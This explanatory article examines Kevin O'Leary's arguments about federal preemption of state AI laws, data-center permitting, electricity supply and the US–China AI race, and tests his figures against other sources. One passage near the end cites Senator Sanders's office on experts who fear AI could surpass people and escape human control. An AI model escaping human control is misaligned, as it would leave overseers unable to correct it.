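# Kevin O'Leary on federal AI rules, data centers and the race with China

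## Who is Kevin O'Leary, and how does he see AI?

Kevin O'Leary (born 1954) is a Canadian investor and television personality, known to American viewers from *Shark Tank*, on which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. Since 2024 he has also promoted very large data centers for artificial intelligence, first in Alberta and then in Utah. On television, on X and in print, he argues that the United States is losing ground to China in AI because of regulation and slow permitting (the land, water, air quality and power approvals a developer needs before building). He would profit from the changes he recommends, which is a good reason to check his figures but not evidence that they are wrong.

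O'Leary made his name in educational software. In 1986 he and two partners started a company called SoftKey in a Toronto basement, and it grew by buying its competitors. In 1995 SoftKey paid $606 million for The Learning Company and took its name. Four years later the toy maker Mattel bought the combined business for $4.2 billion. Mattel had projected a $50 million profit from the acquisition but soon took a $105 million loss and fired O'Leary. Shareholders sued, accusing Mattel's executives and O'Leary, among others, of misleading investors about the health of the software business. Mattel settled for $122 million in 2003. O'Leary disputed the accusations and blamed the technology crash and a clash between the two management teams.

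A smaller deal comes closer to his current work with data centers. In 2003 O'Leary invested in StorageNow, a Canadian developer of climate-controlled storage facilities, and joined its board. A property trust bought the company in 2007 for $110 million, and O'Leary made more than $4.5 million on a stake first valued at $500,000. Developers of storage facilities, like those of many data centers, charge rent to house other people's property.

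He became a public figure through television, joining the Canadian show *Dragons' Den* in 2006 and its American version, *Shark Tank*, in 2009, playing the blunt investor nicknamed "Mr. Wonderful". In January 2017 he entered the race to lead the Conservative Party of Canada, but he withdrew in April, citing weak support in Quebec. He welcomed Donald Trump's election victory in 2024 and visited him at Mar-a-Lago in 2025. He now chairs O'Leary Ventures, which invests in young companies, and O'Leary Digital, which develops data-center campuses.

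### The People's Bid for TikTok

In January 2025 O'Leary was also trying to buy TikTok. Congress had passed a law the year before to ban the video app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the American business. The billionaire Frank McCourt had been gathering buyers since May 2024 through Project Liberty, an organization he founded to give people more control over their data online. When Project Liberty announced that O'Leary had joined, it cited his more than 10 million social media followers, and it took over the list he had opened for small investors who wanted a share. Fortune (2025) reported that the group sent ByteDance its formal offer on January 9, a day before the Supreme Court heard arguments on the law.

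O'Leary's offer for TikTok was $20 billion in cash, according to Fox Business' *O'Leary defends his TikTok offer now competing against MrBeast as 'only' viable option*. A Project Liberty spokesperson told Entrepreneur that investors had committed more than that. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Billionaire Bidders* did not name the backers, describing them only as large investors and companies.

The offer left out TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which video each user sees next. China had been unwilling to let anyone buy it, according to Briefly's *Billionaire investor Frank McCourt is not giving up on his dream of acquiring TikTok*. O'Leary gave a legal reason, telling Fox Business viewers that the Supreme Court's ruling upholding the law barred a buyer from using even one line of the Chinese code, so only a group with its own technology could take over the app. McCourt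 said his group had built that technology, but nobody had run it at anything near TikTok's scale. Project Liberty's network had fewer than 2 million users, by The Daily Beast's count, while TikTok had 170 million in the United States.

O'Leary also said, correctly, that only Trump and Xi Jinping could settle the matter. The White House and the Chinese government agreed on a sale in principle in September 2025, and it closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Schulze (2026) in *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) put the value at about $14 billion, so the People's Bid, which excluded the algorithm, had offered about $6 billion more. The new owners license the algorithm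 from ByteDance and are retraining it on American users' data, although O'Leary had told viewers that the Court had ruled out using any of the algorithm.

### What a data center does, and what O'Leary would earn from one

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers with specialized chips. Some of the chips train AI models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until a model gets better at predicting text, images or code. Others run the finished models when someone asks a question. The industry calls the processing capacity for both jobs "compute". The site needs a large, steady supply of electricity, and it needs cooling because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat.

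The company that owns a data center often does not own the computers inside it. A developer secures land, power and permits, then looks for a tenant. The most valuable tenants are hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, such as Microsoft and Google, though some of them also build their own. A tenant may take a whole campus or share one, and O'Leary Digital says it can accommodate either, according to TechRepublic's *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary Plots Massive Data Centers Across US, Canada* (2026).

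A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, like the speed on a car's speedometer. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures how much electricity the site uses over a period, like the distance on the odometer. A year has 8,760 hours, so a campus that draws 1 GW continuously uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year.

As of March 2026, O'Leary Digital planned 7.5 GW of generating capacity at each of its two campuses. If both ran at full capacity all year, together they would produce about 131 TWh. Actual output would be lower, since power plants stop for maintenance and demand varies. News reports sometimes refer to "gigawatts of computing power", which is confusing because a gigawatt measures electrical power. How much computing a tenant gets from that power depends on the chips and on how much of it goes to cooling.

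In a video reported in *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary says if he were 25 today, he'd chase...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), O'Leary called data centers AI's biggest "pain point" and described building them as real-estate development. He called the demand "insatiable", and there is support for that. Goldman Sachs Research expects data centers' power demand to rise 165% by the end of the decade, and Morgan Stanley Wealth Management's chief investment officer put the hyperscalers' spending on data centers and related items at close to $400 billion a year. The same article puts the capacity now under construction at only about 5 GW. O'Leary's two campuses would add up to three times that. The shortage helps explain his plans, but it does not guarantee that tenants will choose his sites.

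O'Leary would benefit directly from faster permitting. O'Leary Digital had about 26,000 acres under development in March 2026. Until such land has approvals and electricity, it is of little use to tenants, and the developer pays for engineers, lawyers and financing without collecting rent. Faster approvals would shorten that period. Lighter rules on AI itself would help him less directly, by lowering costs for the companies that might rent from him and for the businesses he owns that use or sell AI.

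O'Leary has put money into Bitzero, a data-center company, and created WonderEngine, which sells small companies tools to improve their social media marketing. Sportskeeda's *It gives you option value* reported that he said on a podcast he had invested heavily in AI. In the March 2026 video, he advised ambitious 25-year-olds to either develop data centers or help small businesses adopt AI. The advice may be sound, and he is investing his own money in what he recommends, but listeners should know that he is already in both businesses.

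### Jobs, investing and "just a tool"

O'Leary was enthusiastic about AI as an investment before his data center projects. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, he said he would probably invest in its maker, OpenAI. Mollman (2023), in *Kevin O'Leary says he'll likely invest in ChatGPT maker OpenAI*, reported that O'Leary was already using the chatbot for about half his searches. O'Leary compared its power to disrupt with that of Amazon, whose shares he had bought early.

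O'Leary has mostly been reassuring about AI's effect on work. In an interview clip from June 2025, the host asked him whether AI would replace chief executives or make them ten times richer. He said it would make everyone ten times richer if they learn to use it, according to Soap Central's *Shark Tank investor Kevin O'Leary shares insights on benefits of using the...* In December 2025, he told the Fox News host Brian Kilmeade that people always worry about change, but that color television never wiped out radio. "AI is just a tool," he said, according to Fox News' *Kevin O'Leary sounds alarm as China surges ahead on AI*.

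The comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who worry about AI and jobs are asking what happens to the workers. Radio survived as a medium, but a medium can survive with far fewer workers.

Elsewhere, he has been franker about AI's effect on jobs. In a Fox Business interview that he shared on X, he acknowledged that AI is replacing jobs and then discussed the savings at his own companies, according to JBizNews' *Kevin O'Leary Says 'I Know' AI Is Killing Jobs, But His Companies...*. He gave his fullest account on the podcast *The Iced Coffee Hour* on March 29, 2026, which IBTimes UK covered in *Kevin O'Leary Says Content Creators Are Now More Valuable Than Engineers*. Asked whether AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, he said no. He said nobody knows what the transition will look like, but AI will create industries nobody has thought of yet.

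Most of the evidence he gave on the podcast is about how AI benefits owners. He credited AI with a 20% rise in cash flow across his private companies over two years. His watch-insurance business now issues a policy in nine seconds instead of two weeks. He also pointed to Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, which had announced in February that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey tied the decision to AI tools, and the shares rose nearly 17%. These examples are consistent with AI making companies more profitable with fewer people, but they don't show where the displaced workers will go.

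Only one of O'Leary's examples relates to new work: the pay of social media creators at his companies. He said it had risen from $48,000 a year to $250,000, with the best contractors earning $500,000 or more. He attributed the increase to being able to measure each week how many customers they bring in. That is good news for people with that skill, but the example covers one role at one investor's companies, and he did not say how many creators he employs.

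He undercut the Block example himself by saying that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring or weak finances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called this practice "AI washing". If he is right, a layoff announcement that mentions AI is poor evidence of whether AI is causing job losses.

In the same conversation he predicted that AI would cause at least one major industry or asset class to fall 80% within twelve months, by the end of March 2027, and he named financial services as especially exposed. An economy can gain jobs overall while one industry collapses, so the forecast is compatible with his color-television remark of three months earlier, but it makes "just a tool" a poor summary of what he expects.

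Chief executives also expect AI to cut jobs. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% said they expected it to reduce headcount within two years, according to IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). Executives can misjudge a technology or exaggerate savings to please investors, so their forecast may be wrong. Even if it is right, O'Leary's claim about new industries could still hold, because companies that do not exist yet could replace the lost jobs. But the worry about job losses is hard to attribute to a general fear of change when nearly all the surveyed executives, who make hiring decisions, expect them too. Testing O'Leary's optimism would require employment records that follow displaced workers into their next jobs and separate AI's effect from ordinary restructuring.

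He thinks people will keep a role. He said on the podcast that AI will handle implementation and execution, but that human thinking is random enough to remain useful. He said his own best ideas come to him on an early-morning bike ride. He is also building an AI clone of himself that reproduces his voice and speech patterns, and he expected that within about a month his wife would be unable to tell it from him on screen.

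O'Leary has said little in public about the risks of losing control of AI systems or of people misusing them. He has said that employers could use AI in background checks to identify people who joined pro-Palestinian protests, a use that many would find troubling. He talks most about the danger of the US falling behind China. In the December 2025 interview, he warned that China would turn a lead in AI into economic and military dominance, and he blamed American rules for letting that lead develop.

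## What does he want from Washington, and would a single federal AI standard deliver it?

O'Leary's complaints about American rules are mostly about permits. In early December 2025 he wrote on X that China was winning because "it takes years just to get permits approved", according to Benzinga's *Kevin O'Leary, Jensen Huang Warn US Falling Behind China* (2025). A few days later Trump signed an executive order against state laws on how companies develop, sell or use AI systems. Ten days after the signing, O'Leary blamed permitting again on Fox News. He also told Scripps News, on a trip to Washington to argue for looser restrictions on data centers, that China builds power faster because "they don't have to worry about the permitting" (KOAA, *'They're our adversary'*).

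In June 2026, about two weeks after a draft House bill to override state AI laws appeared, O'Leary talked to Fox News about turbines, cooling and Chinese electricity. In those remarks, as reported, he didn't mention state AI laws or ask Congress to override them. He may well favor an override, but the people arguing for one publicly are chiefly Trump and David Sacks, a venture capitalist with large AI investments who led the administration's AI policy.

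O'Leary dislikes AI regulation in general. "The best regulator for AI is the market itself," he said in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Kevin O'Leary warns against putting 'harness' on AI*. He reasoned that AI takes enormous amounts of capital. Expense does limit who can build a large model, and investors will ask whether it can make money. But they have less reason to ask whether it harms people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and protecting those people is the usual argument for having a regulator.

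He has also told Washington to learn from Europe. In a Fox News interview covered in The Times of India's *Canadian billionaire Kevin O'Leary to US government*, he said that Europe regulated so heavily after the Second World War that its innovators and their money moved to the United States. He contrasted it with the United Arab Emirates, which he ranks third in the world in AI and which he said has nothing to do with European-style rules. But the Emirates also have cheap gas and very large state investment funds, so light regulation alone probably doesn't explain their success.

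In the same interview he also asked for a better power grid, a welcome for foreign talent, and an end to restrictions on exporting AI chips. He would sell the chips even to rivals because he thinks this strengthens American dominance, a surprising position given that he calls China an adversary. Washington already controls chip exports and immigration, so it could grant those two requests without any new power over the states.

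### The case for one rulebook

In a November 2025 post quoted in PBS's *Trump considers order to override state regulations on artificial intelligence*, Trump wrote that without one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, "China will easily catch us in the A.I. race." The argument is that a company selling across the country has to comply with many different state AI laws, and the cost slows American companies down while their Chinese competitors deal with one national set of rules. On this reasoning, Congress should write one standard for the whole country.

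Sacks made a similar case in January 2026, telling Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that 1,200 different state AI laws could make the country lose the race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). He also complained about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data center construction, a separate issue from state AI laws.

Trump and O'Leary disagree about who is ahead in AI. On December 8 Trump wrote that the United States was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but would not stay in front without "One Rulebook", according to LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). Less than two weeks later O'Leary told Fox News viewers that China was "kicking our heinies". If Trump is right, American companies kept their lead while states were passing AI laws, so those laws had not yet done much damage.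 The case for a single federal standard then depends on what later state laws would do.

### How preemption works, and how far it has got

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's supremacy clause, and Congress has to pass a statute to use it against state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* explains. A president cannot preempt state laws by signing an order.

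The statute would be hard to write. Congress would have to define AI, and an overly broad definition could override state rules on ordinary software. It would also have to decide whether to override every state AI law or only some, such as those on how companies develop models.

Hung (2026) discusses further limits set by the Constitution and the courts. Congress can override a state's law, but under the anti-commandeering principle it cannot order the state to run a federal program. Courts also tend to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas the states have traditionally governed. Land use is one of the oldest of those areas, which matters a lot to O'Leary as a data center developer.

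The first big attempt came in the summer of 2025, when Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz tried to put a multi-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. According to LawAI, a legal research group, they kept softening it. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five, exempted generally applicable laws, and tied it to new federal broadband money. It still failed after Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee hesitated at the last minute, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

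Only one senator voted against removing the moratorium, so nearly all of its own backers must have voted to remove it. The vote shows that the deal had collapsed, but not that 99 senators reject preemption in every form. Still, supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed again.

Opinion on a federal override also crosses party lines. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said it would put "every state in handcuffs" and doubted that Congress would ever produce a standard. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, which has its own AI law, wanted Congress to preempt the states, according to WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws*.

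Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on November 20, 2025, and the White House apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). He signed the final version on December 11, telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the worst of them. He also threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states over their AI laws. Sacks said the administration would go after only "the most onerous examples" and would leave child safety measures alone, according to Nashua Telegraph's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025).

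Without a federal AI statute to cite, the task force has to sue on weaker legal grounds. One is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that favor local businesses over those from other states. A state that burdened outside AI developers and exempted its own would probably lose such a case, but most state AI laws don't do this. In an analysis of the leaked draft, LawAI predicted that the state laws the draft named, and the best-known state laws on the safety of advanced models, would likely survive. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also doubted that the administration could do by order what it had failed to get from Congress. The next president can also revoke the order, as Sehgal (2026) told Vermont's legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*.

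In June 2026 the effort returned to Congress with a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years, far less than the original ten. But by late September neither Congress nor Trump seemed likely to act on AI before the November midterms, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Only a weak measure on AI's effect on electricity bills had a plausible chance. The states therefore went into the midterms with their AI laws still in place.

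### Does the argument hold?

Sacks's 1,200 laws are a number he fears states could reach, and bills that fail create no compliance costs. In 2025 all 50 states considered AI bills, but 38 of them adopted about 100 measures in total, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

Existing state AI laws cover subjects as different as employment, health care, consumer protection and election interference, according to McDermott's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation*. A company that makes hiring software can mostly ignore the rules on election ads. Even 100 laws a year would be a lot if every company had to follow all of them, but since many won't apply to a given company, the total is a poor measure of the cost to any one of them.

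The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes the strongest claim about cost, which is that innovation stops or moves abroad when compliance costs exceed a company's development budget. That is no doubt true for a company in that position, but it is unclear how many companies are. A start-up with five employees and customers in 30 states might be, while the hyperscalers O'Leary would like as tenants surely are not. A useful estimate would also have to subtract the cost of complying with the federal standard, which would require legal work too.

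The comparison with China is weaker than Trump made it sound. China's government regulates AI businesses closely, especially foreign ones, and will probably grant itself "strong exceptions" to its own rules, according to an expert interviewed in Fortune (2025). Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that China's advantage is having the same rules in every province. The Fortune commentary makes this argument while acknowledging that Beijing does not regulate lightly.

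That answer rests the argument on uniformity, but O'Leary's own example of Europe weakens it. The European Union's AI Act is a single rulebook for 27 countries, and Fortune called it the most comprehensive AI regulation in the world. O'Leary objects to Europe's rules because they are strict. If he is right that strictness drives companies away, one strict American standard could be worse for them than 50 state regimes, most of them mild. He would need Congress to write a light standard, and preemption doesn't guarantee that.

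Critics worry that Congress will remove the state laws and put nothing in their place. According to LawAI, the 2025 moratorium would have done roughly that. Critics made the same complaint about Trump's order. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry, warned of a "vacuum for accountability" in *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*, because no national framework was ready to enact. Scott Kosnoff, an expert quoted in American Banker's *Trump executive order seeks to gut state AI laws*, called it "dangerous and irresponsible" to preempt first and write a standard later.

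The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) gives the fullest reply. It argues that preemption is not an amnesty, because AI companies would still have to obey the law, but without duplicate or conflicting state versions of it. It also argues that a federal standard might be tougher than the state ones, and that Congress can weigh national security and competition with China, which a state legislature has little reason to consider.

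The Center also compares AI to bicycles. States make cyclists wear helmets but don't regulate bicycle design, and the Center argues that they could likewise govern how schools or police use AI and leave regulation of its development to Washington. This division is sensible, but it works for bicycles because a federal safety standard exists. Congress has yet to write the equivalent for AI, so the analogy supports preempting the states when a standard passes, not before.

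A middle position is for Congress to set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, wants a floor for dangers such as threats to national security. He thinks many state legislatures working in parallel will find good ideas that a single regulator would miss. He also cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". A floor would answer the complaint about a vacuum, but it would not give Trump his one rulebook, because companies would still face different rules in states that went beyond the minimum.

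The case for a federal standard is reasonable, and strongest for small companies that sell in many states. The claim that state AI laws are making the US lose the race to China needs evidence of what those laws cost, which a count of them doesn't provide.

### AI laws and building permits

None of this would do much to address O'Leary's main complaint, which is about permits. A state AI law might require a company to test a chatbot or disclose that it uses software to screen job applicants, while a permit applies to a particular piece of land. Trump conflated the two when he signed the December order, saying that investment would be impossible if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". That could be true of a company selling an AI product nationwide, but a data center needs approval only where it is located.

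The order itself treats them separately. It calls for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with some exemptions. In *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) point to two of them, laws about children and state governments' own use of AI. Data center infrastructure is also exempt, except for generally applicable permitting reforms. Trump had addressed permits in a separate July 2025 order, which told federal agencies to reduce the regulatory burdens slowing data center construction. Courts would be reluctant to read the June 2026 draft's three-year override of AI laws as covering local zoning unless Congress said so clearly.

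O'Leary could therefore still wait for the same approvals even if Trump and Sacks get everything they want on state AI laws, because lower costs for his tenants would not speed up his permits.

Much of the resistance he faces is local. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out all the incumbents on the ballot after the town council backed a $6 billion data center, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on building new data centers, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed. A moratorium like Maine's would hurt O'Leary far more than a law on chatbots.

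National rules can hurt O'Leary too. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on data centers, which would be almost the worst national rule for him. O'Leary says he likes Sanders, but he had dismissed his call for a halt as "surrendering leadership", according to Benzinga's *Kevin O'Leary Says He Loves Bernie Sanders*.

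A permitting bill would help O'Leary more than any other federal bill, and Congress has been working on permitting separately. *House Science Committee takes on data center permitting* (Davidson, 2026) reported that a House science subcommittee planned a hearing on data center permits for February 2026. The full committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, made nearly the same argument as O'Leary in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*, contrasting China's state-directed building with American permitting delays and environmental reviews.

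Agreement on the problem has not quickly produced a law. Republicans disagree about how far to streamline the rules, and critics in both parties fear that fast-tracked data centers would strain the grid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. Talks with Democrats were still going on in May 2026, held up by a dispute over who should pay for power lines that cross one state to serve another, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform*.

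Even a good federal permitting law would leave states and counties with a large say over what gets built on their land. In June 2026 the president of Utah's Senate called for a 75% cut in the footprint of Stratos, O'Leary's campus there, and O'Leary agreed to shrink it (Wehner, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says Utah AI data center project will shrink*). Utah also has an AI law, but the senator objected to the size of the site.

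## Does electricity decide the AI race with China, as he says?

O'Leary's complaint about permits is part of a larger argument about electricity. "Power equals AI, and I mean electricity," he told Fox News in December 2025. He says China builds power faster because nobody there has to wait for permits, so it will end up with more compute and better AI. In June 2026 he told Fox News that the country with the best AI will have the best economy and military, and will "win all the wars because it's going robotically".

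He has argued this since at least May 2025, when he said on Fox Business that communities kept voting down AI sites because they could raise electricity bills by up to 15%. Sportskeeda quoted him as saying "we're gonna lose the AI race to China" unless the country tapped energy it wasn't yet using. In the December interview, he said China's leader can order a 1.4 GW facility and have it in 11 months, while North American developers go through seven years of permitting.

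In April 2026, O'Leary told Scripps News that competition with China was "the only reason" he was pursuing data centers, according to KOAA. That explanation omits the rent he would collect. By August he was "nervous" about the growth of Chinese data centers, according to a summary of a Fox radio interview in *THESE DUDES HAVE A PLAN* (Rolfsen, 2026). He also said business leaders had done a poor job of promoting modern data-center technology.

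### How fast each country builds

In January 2026 O'Leary said that China had added 500 GW of power in 24 months and the United States "zero" (Mishra, *Kevin O'Leary Issues Stark Warning On US Energy Grid Vs. China*, 2026). He was wrong about the United States and probably understated how much China had added. China added 543 GW in 2025 alone, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. China still added about ten times as much.

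"Zero" is closer to the truth for plants that can run day and night. American fossil fuel and nuclear capacity together grew by less than 0.8 GW in 2025, according to Electrek (2026). Gas grew by 5.7 GW, but declines in coal and oil offset most of that, and nuclear added almost nothing. Most of the 53 GW was solar and batteries, and batteries store electricity but don't generate it. A data center needs steady power, so a gigawatt of solar is less useful to it than a gigawatt of gas.

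The same discount applies to China, where solar and wind made up 80% of the new capacity. But China's coal and gas capacity also grew by about 93 GW. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst quoted in The Star, expects coal and gas plants to run far less of the time with so many new plants. The unused capacity is wasteful for the power companies, but it could help a data center that needs a lot of electricity soon.

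It is less clear whether permits explain the gap. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, 62% more than the year before, even though Congress had passed no permitting bill. Some of these projects may be delayed, and more than three-quarters of the planned capacity is again solar and batteries. But if developers build most of it, the existing rules allow more growth than O'Leary suggests.

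His figures for data centers are less well supported. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks construction of the largest American sites through satellite images and permit filings. GlobeSt (2026) reported that these sites took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose warnings about China resemble O'Leary's, estimated about three years.

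This doesn't disprove the seven years, because Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing or construction, and a developer may have waited years for permits by then. But seven years can hardly be typical of AI campuses. Five American sites were due to reach a gigawatt in 2026, according to Quartz (2026), less than four years after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. O'Leary's own Utah project won county approval about four months after he first discussed it with the governor, according to Slate, though it still needed water rights.

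The 11-month Chinese facility also looks doubtful, at least as a data center. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) write in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that China takes 12 months to build 100 megawatts, a fourteenth of O'Leary's 1.4 gigawatts. The closest match to his example is Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee whose developers aimed to reach a gigawatt in 12 months.

### What else holds up American sites

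A developer with every permit still needs transformers, which convert electricity to the voltage a site can use, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. American companies buy much of this equipment from China. Trump has declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, and restrictions on Chinese units would probably worsen the shortage, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026). Faster permits alone would leave more developers competing for the same scarce transformers.

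Financing problems and local opposition can also stop a project. Epoch AI examined the seven sites of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-center program, and expected difficulty with financing and equipment. It also considered political opposition an obstacle because Lordstown, home to one of the sites, had banned future data centers.

China's AI companies face little local opposition to their data centers, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026). O'Leary has a point, because American opponents have the most power at permit hearings. But a law that shortened the hearings would not win the neighbors over, and it might make them angrier.

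The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, supports part of his case. It found that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but called the US lead fragile because constraints from the grid, permitting and political opposition were all tightening.

### Chips against electricity

Having more electricity doesn't by itself put a country ahead in AI. China has much more power than the United States, but Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it will end 2026 with a little over 24 GW of data-center capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States.

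That lead is real but smaller than a popular comparison suggests. Benzinga cited figures from the data company Statista that show 4,165 data centers in the United States and 381 in China. Everlyn and colleagues found more than 1,000 in China, so the Statista count must miss most of them.

The gap between the US and China is much wider in AI computing than in data-center capacity. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They describe China's energy as abundant and attribute Huawei's weaker chips to US export controls, which restrict the chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy.

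Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects the power available to the computers to roughly double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, but computing capacity to rise by only about three-quarters. At the largest American sites, computing capacity is growing faster than power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months. American developers are getting more computing from each watt, mostly because they can buy better chips.

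Chinese AI companies are short of chips more than of electricity. Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it busy. China's supply of this memory should grow a lot by 2028, but Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has already shelved a plan to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home.

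This makes O'Leary's wish to sell American chips even to rivals hard to defend. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China could combine those chips with its electricity to run the data centers O'Leary is worried about. Exports might still strengthen American dominance, as he hopes, if Chinese companies came to depend on Nvidia, but China would have the computing power in the meantime.

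Compute doesn't decide the race alone, either. Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the American lead at nine months in late November 2026, up from a previous three to six months. Chinese companies had kept up by smuggling Nvidia chips, renting others in data centers abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three practices that month, so the lead may grow further.

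A country also needs compute to use a good model across its economy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year but that the United States would have a lasting advantage in the number and quality of its chips. O'Leary's phrase "the best AI" doesn't distinguish between the quality of a country's models and its capacity to run them. A country with a slightly worse model and far more computers to run it on might gain more economically.

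The best argument for O'Leary's view is about the next decade. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's massive construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. If Huawei's chips improve enough, or if smuggling or a policy change brings in better ones, China will have the electricity to run them, while American companies may own chips they can't power.

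Anthropic, which competes directly with the Chinese labs, estimated in July 2025 that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028 and asked for easier permitting. So O'Leary is right that power could limit American AI, but at present chips limit China's more.

### Sanders's moratorium and the idea of a race

Sanders first called for a data-center moratorium on December 16, 2025, according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk Exchange Sharp Words* (2025). O'Leary answered on X in January that a halt would only move the investment elsewhere and that China would gain the most. Benzinga reported that he also warned China could turn the advantage into military power, including autonomous weapons aimed at Taiwan.

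Sanders's March 2026 bill partly addresses this. It would ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from his office. An American company couldn't simply ship its chips to the Persian Gulf and build there. Chinese companies would have to rely mostly on Huawei, which can't currently meet their demand.

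O'Leary's objection is stronger if the halt is long. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on the climate, electricity bills, job losses and the sharing of AI's profits, which could take many years. Existing American data centers would keep running, but a nine-month lead might not last through a halt that long. The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

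Sanders's reasons for a moratorium go beyond land and electricity. *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, from his Senate office, cites experts who fear that AI could become smarter than people and escape human control. If they are right, winning the race would not protect Americans, because an uncontrollable system is dangerous whichever country builds it. O'Leary's claim that the leader will win all the wars adds to the danger, because a government would have little reason to stop for safety tests if it believed him. Still, an American pause wouldn't make China pause. That would probably take an agreement between the two governments, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's argument.

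Others doubt the promoters' account of the race. Naked Capitalism's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (2026) describes the race as a pretext for building data centers and asks why beating China requires such enormous ones. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote after a trip to Silicon Valley that he found "very few 'American values'" guiding AI there, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). If he is right, an American victory would do less for American values than its supporters assume.

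American companies profit from the idea of a race, but they didn't invent all of it, since Chinese state media use the same language. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, agrees with O'Leary that electricity is Washington's weak point, though a state newspaper has its own reasons to say so.

### Joining Canada's energy to the American economy

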